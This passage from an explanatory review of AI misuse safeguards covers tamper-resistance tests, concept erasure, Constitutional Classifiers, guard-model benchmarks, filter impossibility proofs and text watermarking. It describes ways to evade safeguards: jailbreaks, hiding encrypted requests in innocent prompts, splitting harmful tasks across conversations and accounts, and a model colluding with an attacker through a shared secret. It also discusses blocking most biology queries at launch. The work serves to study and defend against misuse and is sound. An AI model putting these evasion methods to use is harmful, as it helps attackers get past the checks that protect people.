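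O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering lasted in this experiment because it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. That would also fit the image results, where filtering did not last. A language model can't easily work out an obscure laboratory fact from the rest of its training, whereas an image model can draw a new scene by combining common objects. If this is right, filtering should work better against weapons instructions than against abuse imagery. The hypothesis is plausible, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

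A finer method deletes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps the harmless parts of a page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this gives a better trade-off than deleting documents, works better as models grow, and resists hostile fine-tuning. The paper calls for tests on models larger than 7 billion parameters, a small size by current standards.

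### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training starts with a model that already has the knowledge to answer harmful requests. Developers give it examples of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with useful answers. Alternatively, they show it two answers to the same request and reward the better one. Training changes the model's weights to make refusal the more likely response to a harmful request. Testers then measure how often the model gives harmful help, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how well it performs on ordinary tasks.

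Fine-tuning takes less compute than retraining from scratch and can cover many subjects at once, but the knowledge stays in the model. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around underlying abilities, which more fine-tuning can quickly revive.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this. It applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight language models, including five with added defences. For every combination of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%. The limit excludes models that agree to everything but can no longer reason, since they aren't much use to an attacker.

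A harmfulness score from 0 to 1 measured whether an answer complied with the request and how specific and convincing it was. Every model tested scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals.

The added defences mostly failed. The best known of them, TAR, trains a model against simulated tampering. It reduced the worst score for one 8-billion-parameter model from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any attack the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, against 0.45 for the original, so few people would choose to use it. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and a little came from answers in the wrong format.

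Some defences helped against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples, a carefully tuned version of the Booster defence reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. It made almost no difference against the full-strength attack. Such a defence could be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company can limit the number of steps and inspect the data. It is much less useful for a model that anyone can download.

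These experiments also explain why published claims of durability vary so much. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best lasted several hundred when outsiders tested them. The original tests probably used weak attacks, as Nasr and colleagues found for jailbreak defences. Most of the TamperBench models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

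### Erasing a concept from an image model

Researchers have used concept erasing on nudity, weapons and artists' styles. It needs far less computing power than training a new model. It requires the original model, prompts that name the concept and, in some methods, sample pictures of it.

Most of these methods apply to diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. At each step it predicts which part of the current image is noise, and the user's prompt changes that prediction. Erasing teaches the model to respond to the unwanted prompt by moving away from the concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use a typical objective, given here in slightly simplified notation:

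target = ε₀(*z*, *t*, ∅) − λ [ε₀(*z*, *t*, *c*) − ε₀(*z*, *t*, ∅)]

loss = ‖ε_θ(*z*, *t*, *c*) − target‖²

The terms are as follows:

- *z* is the partly noisy image in the compressed form the model works with, and *t* is the current step.
- *c* is the encoded description of the concept to erase, and ∅ is an empty prompt.
- ε₀ is the noise prediction of the original model, which stays frozen. ε_θ is the prediction of the copy in training, whose adjustable weights are θ.
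- The expression in square brackets is the change in the original model's prediction when the prompt names the concept.
- λ is a positive number that sets how strongly to push the other way.
- The loss is the squared distance between the new model's prediction and the target. Training makes it as small as possible.

Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 at one point in the image with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the word "gun", a difference of 0.3. If λ is 1, the new model's target is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1, so it learns to move away from a gun by as much as the original moved towards one.

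This loss does not protect the model's other abilities. Developers have to do that separately, by adding a second term or limiting which weights can change. Testers therefore measure both how often the concept still appears, under plain and hostile prompts, and how good the other images are. A common measure of image quality is FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better.

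Li and colleagues tested whether erasing a concept from a model lasts. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog. With ESD, an established erasing method, the basic measure of how often guns appeared rose from 2% to 24% after the fine-tuning. Under a published attack that searches for effective prompts, it rose from 20% to 51%.

The paper's own method avoids changing the parts of the model that ordinary fine-tuning tends to preserve. The idea is that later training pulls those parts back towards their original state, so any erasing stored there is likely to be lost. With 30 of these components protected, the rate for guns rose from 0% to 6% on the basic test and from 10% to 16% under the attack. Without the protection, the same training objective led to a rise from 0% to 34% on the basic test. This is good evidence that the location of the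 change matters, at least in the older Stable Diffusion models tested.

A low recovery rate can also mean that the model has become worse at drawing. After one type of fine-tuning, a model treated with a competing method, Co-Erasing, drew guns only 10% of the time, but its FID had worsened from 35.9 to 57.2. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) proposes a single score that combines resistance to attack with image quality, using an average that stays low if either is poor. This score helps rank methods, but a developer still needs both numbers to decide whether the loss of quality is acceptable.

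*VisualErase* (2026) observes that even the more robust erasure methods concentrate on text, and that researchers have since recovered erased concepts without using any. Child abuse imagery adds a legal problem, because methods that learn from sample images, such as Li and colleagues', can't lawfully use samples of it. Developers would have to erase a broader, legal concept such as nudity, which would also remove medical and artistic images.

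### Protecting photographs and artworks

People who do not control a model can try to protect their own pictures instead. Tools for this change the image in ways that are hard for a person to see but alter how a model interprets it.

PhotoGuard, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues presented in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), is meant to stop someone from editing a photograph with AI. An image editor first converts a photograph into a compressed code. PhotoGuard searches for a small change δ to the photograph *x* that moves this code close to the code of an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey square:

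minimise ‖E(*x* + δ) − *z*_target‖², with every pixel's change no larger than a fixed limit.

Here E is the editor's encoder and *z*_target is the code of the unrelated picture. If the search succeeds, the editor works from the wrong information and produces an unconvincing result. A slower version targets the entire editing process rather than the encoder alone.

Glaze applies a similar idea to artists' styles. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) designed it so that a model trained on a charcoal portrait, for example, might learn the features of an abstract painting. In their own surveys of artists, Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions. Nightshade, from the same University of Chicago laboratory, is meant to harm models that train on pictures without permission. A protected picture of a dog might teach the model features of a cat. Shan, Ding and colleagues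 (2023) reported that fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt a model's response to a particular prompt.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues later found that simple, widely available image processing defeated Glaze and the other style protections they tested (*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, 2024). *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) identified Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could largely remove them.

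Timing favours the attacker, because an artist has to choose a protection before publishing and can't update copies that others have already saved. Someone who wants to imitate the work can wait for a better removal tool or a new model that the protection doesn't affect. The tools may still discourage casual copying, and Nightshade could make indiscriminate collection more expensive if enough people used it. They are a poor defence against intimate deepfakes, because victims would have to protect every photograph of themselves that anyone posts, including those taken by friends and schools.

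### A protection with a stated strength and cost

The result that developers need is a protection that keeps harmful capability below a stated level after a stated amount of fine-tuning, with a stated loss of ordinary quality. Creţu and colleagues offer a useful way to express the first part. Let *t*₁ be the time an attacker needs to adapt the model, *t*₂ the time to produce and check one output, and *Q* the number of attempts needed for a high chance of success. The protection is strong enough if

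*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q* ≥ *t*_max,

where *t*_max is a period the developer chooses, perhaps many years. A closed model can rely on a very large *Q*, since the company controls access. For an open-weight model, *t*₁ has to do most of the work, and ideally adapting the model would take about as much effort as training a new one.

To make a convincing claim that a protection works, researchers would need to report the number of training steps as well as the attacker's data and computing power. The attacks should include harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate relearning, and someone other than the inventor should choose the settings, as in TamperBench. Any loss of general performance should be measured against an otherwise identical unprotected model. TAR's poor general score shows that this comparison is essential. For abuse imagery, researchers would need several agreed stand-ins, because a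 protection that works for a child wearing glasses may not work for other combinations.

*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to the goal. It reports resistance to up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training, with no measured loss of unrelated ability. However, it covers one field of knowledge in a fairly small text model, and an attacker with better data or more patience might still succeed. Image models are further from the goal. Li and colleagues achieved their 6% after training on pictures of a dog, and they offer no general guarantee against someone who trains the model on the erased concept itself.

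## Filtering what goes in and what comes out

A company that hosts its own model can use separate classifiers to check what goes in and what comes out, and can replace them when a new attack appears without retraining the model. These filters also block some harmless requests, and much of the engineering goes into blocking fewer of them.

### From a written policy to a blocked answer

Anthropic has described its pipeline in unusual detail. It starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted half, the classifier blocks too many harmless questions on the same subject.

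A language model with no refusal training then writes example requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software produces more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate new training data.

The examples train two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier's task is harder because users see an answer as the model writes it. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the service stops the answer.

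Each training label covers a whole answer, but the classifier has to judge from the beginning of one. Sharma and colleagues therefore add up the error at every token:

loss = λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₜ is the estimate after token *t*. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which steadies the training, and λ sets its weight. During training, the highest estimate up to token *t* gradually replaces *p*ₜ. This matches real use, where the service cannot take back a decision to stop.

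In the last step, the service can refuse, cut the answer short, pass the request to a weaker model or suspend the account. This step needs testing too. In one of Anthropic's trials, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which at first looked like a successful jailbreak.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier scores each request from 0 to 1. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off.

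| Block if the score exceeds | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 50 (0.05%) | 58% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 500 (0.5%) | 15% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4,995 (5%) | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 20 more harmful requests but blocks 450 more harmless ones, or about 23 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only 8 more harmful requests and blocks another 4,495 harmless ones, or about 560 for each. That second step makes sense if one missed request could help someone make a weapon, but not if the filter is meant to stop rude jokes.

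Sharma and colleagues first set limits on over-refusal, then tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit was that the filters could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot sessions.

Anthropic accepted far more over-refusal when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. It judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), posted in August, describes the first major correction. Staff rewrote the constitution with expert advice, added detailed exemptions for benign uses and retrained the classifier. In testing, about 85% fewer biology requests triggered the filter.

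A blocked request goes to Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. This makes false positives less disruptive and helps to justify a low threshold for blocking. The filter deliberately covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The company offers some verified life scientists more permissive safeguards on other models.

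In principle, better training can reduce false positives without missing more harmful requests, which changing the threshold cannot do. It is unclear whether that happened here. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't report how many harmful requests the classifier missed before or after the update. Some of the 85% could therefore come from a more permissive boundary.

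### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

The 2025 paper reports tests of two systems, whose results are easy to confuse. For the first, a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to act as red-teamers, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. About 183 participated actively. They tried to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for bounties of up to $15,000. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field.

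Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The best participant answered six questions in full detail across all their reports. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

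The second system used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds excluded from its training, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation. The human red-teamers never attacked this version, so their thousands of hours of testing are evidence about the first system, which refused over a hundred times as much.

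*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two weaknesses that later testing exposed in the design. Attackers could defeat the input classifier by scattering fragments of a harmful request through a long harmless text. They could also defeat an output classifier that checked the answer without the question by having the model answer in code words. Such tricks make the model less useful. In one test, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

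Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. It used 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce this, the team built a cascade in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a stronger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything.

The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe. This is a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. To stop one odd token from triggering it, training averages the score over 16 tokens. The error at each position then counts in proportion to

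*w*ₜ ∝ exp(*z̄*ₜ / τ),

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If a harmful answer has a harmless opening, the opening gets a low score and adds almost nothing to the loss. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer adds a lot. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system combined the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

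Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused | Compute (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
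| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also used different guarded models and some different questions and bounties. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

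### Guard models that anyone can use

Companies without Anthropic's resources can download a guard model, a ready-made classifier for requests and answers. Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian are among the best known. Developers usually publish good scores for their own guards, so tests by outsiders are more informative.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was the most accurate, classifying 85.3% of them correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections but only 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study, many of which presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. The accuracy of one version of Granite Guardian fell by only 6.5 percentage points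 on the new prompts, though it sometimes carried out a harmful request instead of classifying it.

Young suspects that the guards were trained on the public prompts. That is plausible, but more than a third of the public prompts were harmless conversations, which most guards easily classify correctly, while only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless. Some of the fall therefore comes from the new set having fewer easy items. A leading guard still missed most of the new attacks, which is alarming.

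Results for the same guard can vary enormously between tests. The Llama Guard models in Young's study passed 97–99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones. Yet the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 93.9 out of 100 on general English prompts in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025). *SEA-SafeguardBench* used different prompts and a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. A guard can rank harmful prompts above harmless ones quite well and still miss most of them if its default threshold is too high.

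They focused on language, testing 20 models as filters in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, with native speakers writing or checking the texts. Scores were on average 5 to 6 points lower in the regional languages than in English, and lowest in Tamil and Burmese. On general prompts, Llama Guard 4 fell from 92.6 to 84.6, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model used as a filter, fell only from 94.9 to 92.3.

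Local knowledge also seems to matter. When prompts asked for content that breaks a local taboo, most guards did poorly even on the English versions, and Llama Guard 3 scored 56.7. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which tends to fall when a test contains fewer harmful items. Annotators also disagreed more about these cases than about general ones. Some Thais consider criticism of the royal family acceptable and others do not, so no filter could satisfy both groups.

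More recent comparisons come mostly from teams presenting their own guard. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the true positive rate) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *PGuard* (2026) found that no guard led overall across languages, because the best one depended on the benchmark and on whether it was judging requests or answers. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guard with 0.8 billion parameters beat OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard by 8.2 points on one benchmark but trailed the best competitor by 9.3 points on another.

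Images are harder for many of these tools. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.41 for Llama Guard 3 Vision on eight benchmarks that combine pictures and text, compared with 0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model. Llama Guard 3 Vision's scores ranged from 0.80 on one set of jailbreaks to 0.07 on another benchmark. *SingGuard* warns that high scores on jailbreak benchmarks can come from training on the same attack templates. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.51 on *PGuard*'s main test of multilingual requests with images, while the paper's own system scored highest at 0.79.

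F1 also does not show how often a guard blocks harmless material, because the formula leaves out correctly passed items. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for text, images, audio and video, reports the false positive rate as well. It multiplies separate scores for safety, utility and reliability and takes the cube root, so a guard that blocks everything cannot score well. A company choosing a guard should still test it on its own traffic, in its users' languages, at the threshold it plans to use.

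### China's numerical test

China has set pass marks, which the European Code lacks. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the registration of public AI services. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations.

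Its annex on testing describes a reference method. Assessors start with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly, that covers all 31 risks and every language and medium the service supports. They then draw at least 1,000 questions for human review and at least 1,000 for keyword or classifier checks. In each case, at least 90% of the model's outputs must be free of the listed risks.

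Assessors use two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, to measure refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious beliefs, as well as gender, age and health. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

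The second refusal test is sensible, because without it a provider could pass by refusing every sensitive subject. However, with samples of 300, a model whose true refusal rate on forbidden questions is 93% would pass the 95% test by chance about one time in ten.

The 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any later processing, so a provider cannot rely on an output filter to reach it. The standard also requires providers to screen users' input with keywords, classifiers or similar methods, and to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited material. Assessors check that this screening exists, but it does not have to meet a minimum detection rate. The assessment method does not require an attacker who adapts to the service, so a pass shows only how a model handles a fixed set of questions. The standard counts some political speech as a risk, so a high score partly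 reflects censorship of that speech.

### Why some harmful prompts can escape every fast filter

Theoretical work asks whether a good enough filter could ever catch everything. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models it could not. Their main theorem rests on four premises:

- The model is powerful and untrusted, and some prompts make it produce harmful output.
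- There are a great many possible harmless prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings when it is in use.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a long series of steps.

The standard time-lock puzzle asks for the value of

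*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder after dividing by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known method is to square *r* again and again, *t* times, and extra computers do not help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use a shortcut. Take the primes 7 and 11, so that *n* = 77, with *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The shortcut is to reduce the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 modulo (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves 4. The answer is therefore 2⁴ = 16, and ten successive squarings give the same result. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large *t*.

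In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The attacker then writes an innocent-looking prompt whose apparently random word choices encode both the puzzle and the encrypted request. The model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and obey it, but the filter doesn't. No filter that fast can tell the prompt from a harmless one, so a filter that blocked it would have to block harmless prompts too.

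The proof shows that such a model exists by constructing one that searches its input for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model, but reveals little about how often today's filters fail. In practice, an attacker can use far cruder disguises.

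Two further theorems assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, through a shared secret or a published key. Under that assumption, no practical filter can detect the hidden requests, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. A fourth theorem, on output filters, applies only if harmfulness is itself hard to compute. It would be relevant to a business plan whose damage appears years later, but not to harmful text that a classifier can easily recognise.

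### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) presents a different argument that doesn't rely on cryptography. People can divide a complex product into simpler parts. A malicious program, for instance, may consist of functions that all have legitimate uses. A user who knows how the parts fit together can request each one in a separate conversation. If the filter judges one conversation at a time, it will find every request and answer acceptable, and the user can assemble the parts elsewhere. To prevent this, the filter would have to block the parts for everyone.

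The premise about the user's knowledge is the weakest. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a person who could put the letters in order would already know the text. The argument is strongest for people who understand the overall plan and lack only certain components, and weaker for a complete novice unless the model or another source also supplies the plan.

A smaller, unguarded model can do the dividing. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had such a model break dangerous multiple-choice questions into innocent ones, put those to a larger model behind Llama Guard, and combine the answers. They measured how much the attacker learned:

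leakage = *p*_after × log(*p*_after / *p*_before)

Here *p* is the probability that the attacking model gives to the correct answer. If *p* rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.15 with natural logarithms. With one attacking model, average leakage on biology questions was 0.95 for this method and 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak. The filter also raised fewer flags per attack, 0.34 for this method compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On chemistry questions, the method's advantage was not statistically significant with that attacking model, but it was with another.

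The same paper proves that any defence which limits this leakage must also make the model less useful to honest users. The trade-off arises because a chemist and a poisoner may need the same fact. A more accurate classifier can't remove it, because both people may send exactly the same request.

### Watching accounts, strengthening filters and raising costs

The 2023 paper recommends treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. A provider that keeps records across conversations can notice when someone requests something dangerous in parts. Attackers can respond by spreading the requests over many accounts. In one documented case, attackers split an operation against about thirty targets into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

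In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built both an attack of this kind and a defence. Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and clusters it with similar requests from all users. When a cluster accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether they form one campaign. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

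In simulated traffic, the monitor caught 81–87% of campaigns and refused something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% of campaigns and refused something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. The improvement is useful but modest, and it shrinks as the volume of harmless traffic grows. Even a 2.4% false positive rate would be a serious problem on a large service.

An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), similarly found that monitoring across conversations helps, but that attackers who divide up their task can often still evade it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) adds that account-level defences depend on knowing which accounts work together. Stronger identity checks would help link those accounts, but they would also reduce privacy and disadvantage people who cannot or will not identify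 themselves.

Another reply is to make the filter as capable as the model, which removes a premise of the main theorem. Ball and colleagues object that a company with a trustworthy filter of that strength could use it in place of the untrusted model. The objection is weaker when the filter only has to recognise danger and the model does everything else. But such a filter still needs a lot of computation, and a cascade does not fully solve this, because the strong filter checks a disguised request only if the weaker first stage flags it.

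Anthropic's probe may offer a way around this because it reads the model's activations, and the theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals. If a model decodes a hidden request while it works, traces of the decoded request may appear in those activations, where a probe could detect them with little compute. This is a better prospect than making external filters larger, but nobody has proved that it works in general, and an untrustworthy model might represent the request in a form that the probe doesn't detect.

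A filter can be worthwhile without being perfect if it makes attacks difficult enough. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at ten steps in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but a jailbreak that works on one step is likely to work on others. It also assumes the attacker tries each step only once, when a patient attacker could keep trying.

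### A limit on success for a given effort

Many published defences have failed against adaptive attacks, so a low success rate on a fixed list of jailbreaks is weak evidence. A more useful result would have this form:

P(success with effort ≤ *E*) ≤ ε, with a false positive rate ≤ α.

For example, a provider might show that an attacker with 1,000 hours, 100 accounts and full knowledge of the design has at most a 5% chance of getting detailed answers to most of a fixed set of weapons questions. The filter would have to meet that standard while refusing no more than 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It would also need a separate limit on refusals for biologists and chemists, because an average over all users hides how often it refuses the few who ask about these subjects for work.

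Cunningham and colleagues come closest to such a limit. They found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,736 hours, at a refusal rate of 0.05%. If vulnerabilities turn up randomly at a constant rate, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 370 hours. The limit applies only to people like those in the bounty programme. A stronger study would test several classes of attacker, including experts with automated tools, and report each class's effort in hours, queries, accounts and money.

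Once an attacker publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the hours of work it took to find. A provider would therefore also have to report how quickly it detects and blocks a method after people start sharing it. Monitoring across accounts may help. During two months of red-teaming, Brown and colleagues found that their monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as distributed attacks, because the attackers kept reusing variants of the same prompts from different accounts.

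## Watermarks in text

Text that passes every filter can still mislead people about who wrote it. Since copied text cannot carry signed metadata, a provider has to put any watermark in the words. The main methods embed one by controlling the random choices a language model makes as it writes.

### How a key can choose the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

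*p*ₖ = exp(*l*ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ)

Here *l*ₖ is the logit of token *k*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too" and the model gives "hot" a probability of 40%, "salty" 30%, "thick" 20% and "bland" 10%. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.4 produces "hot", one between 0.4 and 0.7 produces "salty", and so on. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

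A watermark replaces the random draw with a calculation from a secret key and the last few words. Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* describes a version that combines the key with the previous four words. The result looks random to anyone without the key, but someone who has the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words fit. If the key only replaced the random number, the checker would also have to run the model again to get its probabilities at every step. Three well-known schemes avoid this.

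### Green lists, keyed numbers and tournaments

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, divide the vocabulary into two lists before each token:

1. Use the previous token to seed a random number generator. A provider can add a secret key.
2. Use the generator to put a share γ of the vocabulary on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list.
3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token and recalculate the probabilities.
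4. Sample the next token as usual.

If "hot" and "thick" are green and δ is 2, the chance of a green token after "The soup was too" rises from 60% to 92%. The detector rebuilds the lists and counts green tokens. A stricter version bans red tokens, which would sometimes stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a different method in 2022, now usually called Gumbel-max sampling. The key and the preceding text give every candidate word its own number *u* between 0 and 1, and the model outputs the word with the largest value of *u*^(1/*p*). With invented values of *u*, the choice might look like this:

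| Word | Probability *p* | Keyed number *u* | *u*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| salty | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| thick | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| bland | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The word "salty" is selected. The detector doesn't need the probabilities, because it only adds up −log(1 − *u*) for the words in the text, as *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) explains. Unmarked words contribute 1 each on average, while "salty" contributes 1.6.

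SynthID-Text, Google's scheme, holds a knockout tournament, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, set out in detail. With two layers, the software draws four candidates from the model's probabilities, and the same word can appear more than once. The key and the previous four tokens give each word a score of 0 or 1 for each layer. Suppose the draw produces each of the four words once:

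| Word | Layer 1 score | Layer 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 1 | 0 |
| salty | 0 | 1 |
| thick | 1 | 1 |
| bland | 0 | 0 |

In the first layer, "hot" beats "salty" and "thick" beats "bland". In the second, "thick" beats "hot" and becomes the next word. Ties are settled at random. The detector averages the scores of all the words in a passage, and the average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Google's experiments generally used 30 layers. Literally running that many would take over a billion draws per token, so the software can calculate the outcome more directly.

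### Whether the mark changes the odds

Averaged over all possible keys, Aaronson's method leaves each word's probability unchanged. It picks the word with the largest *u*^(1/*p*), which is also the word with the smallest −log(*u*)/*p*. That quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate *p*, and among several such events, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate.

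The tournament also leaves each word's average probability unchanged, provided that each match has exactly two competitors. Both competitors are drawn from the same probabilities, and the key is equally likely to favour either. With three competitors the averages change, because a common word often enters twice but gets only one score. If there are only two possible words and one has a 70% chance, a three-way match reduces its average chance to about 68%. Google offers larger matches for providers who want a stronger mark and will accept some loss of quality.

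Green lists change how often words appear on average. With half the vocabulary green and a boost of δ = 2, a word with a 70% probability would come up only about 65% of the time across all possible lists, because the boost helps unlikely words more than likely ones.

Some watermarks leave a model's word probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, but this guarantee is weaker in practice because a provider normally keeps one key for a long time. With Aaronson's Gumbel-max method, the same key and context always produce the same word, so people who ask the same question may get the same answer. SynthID-Text also reduces variety between answers, but in Google's tests it did so less than Gumbel-max at the same watermark strength.

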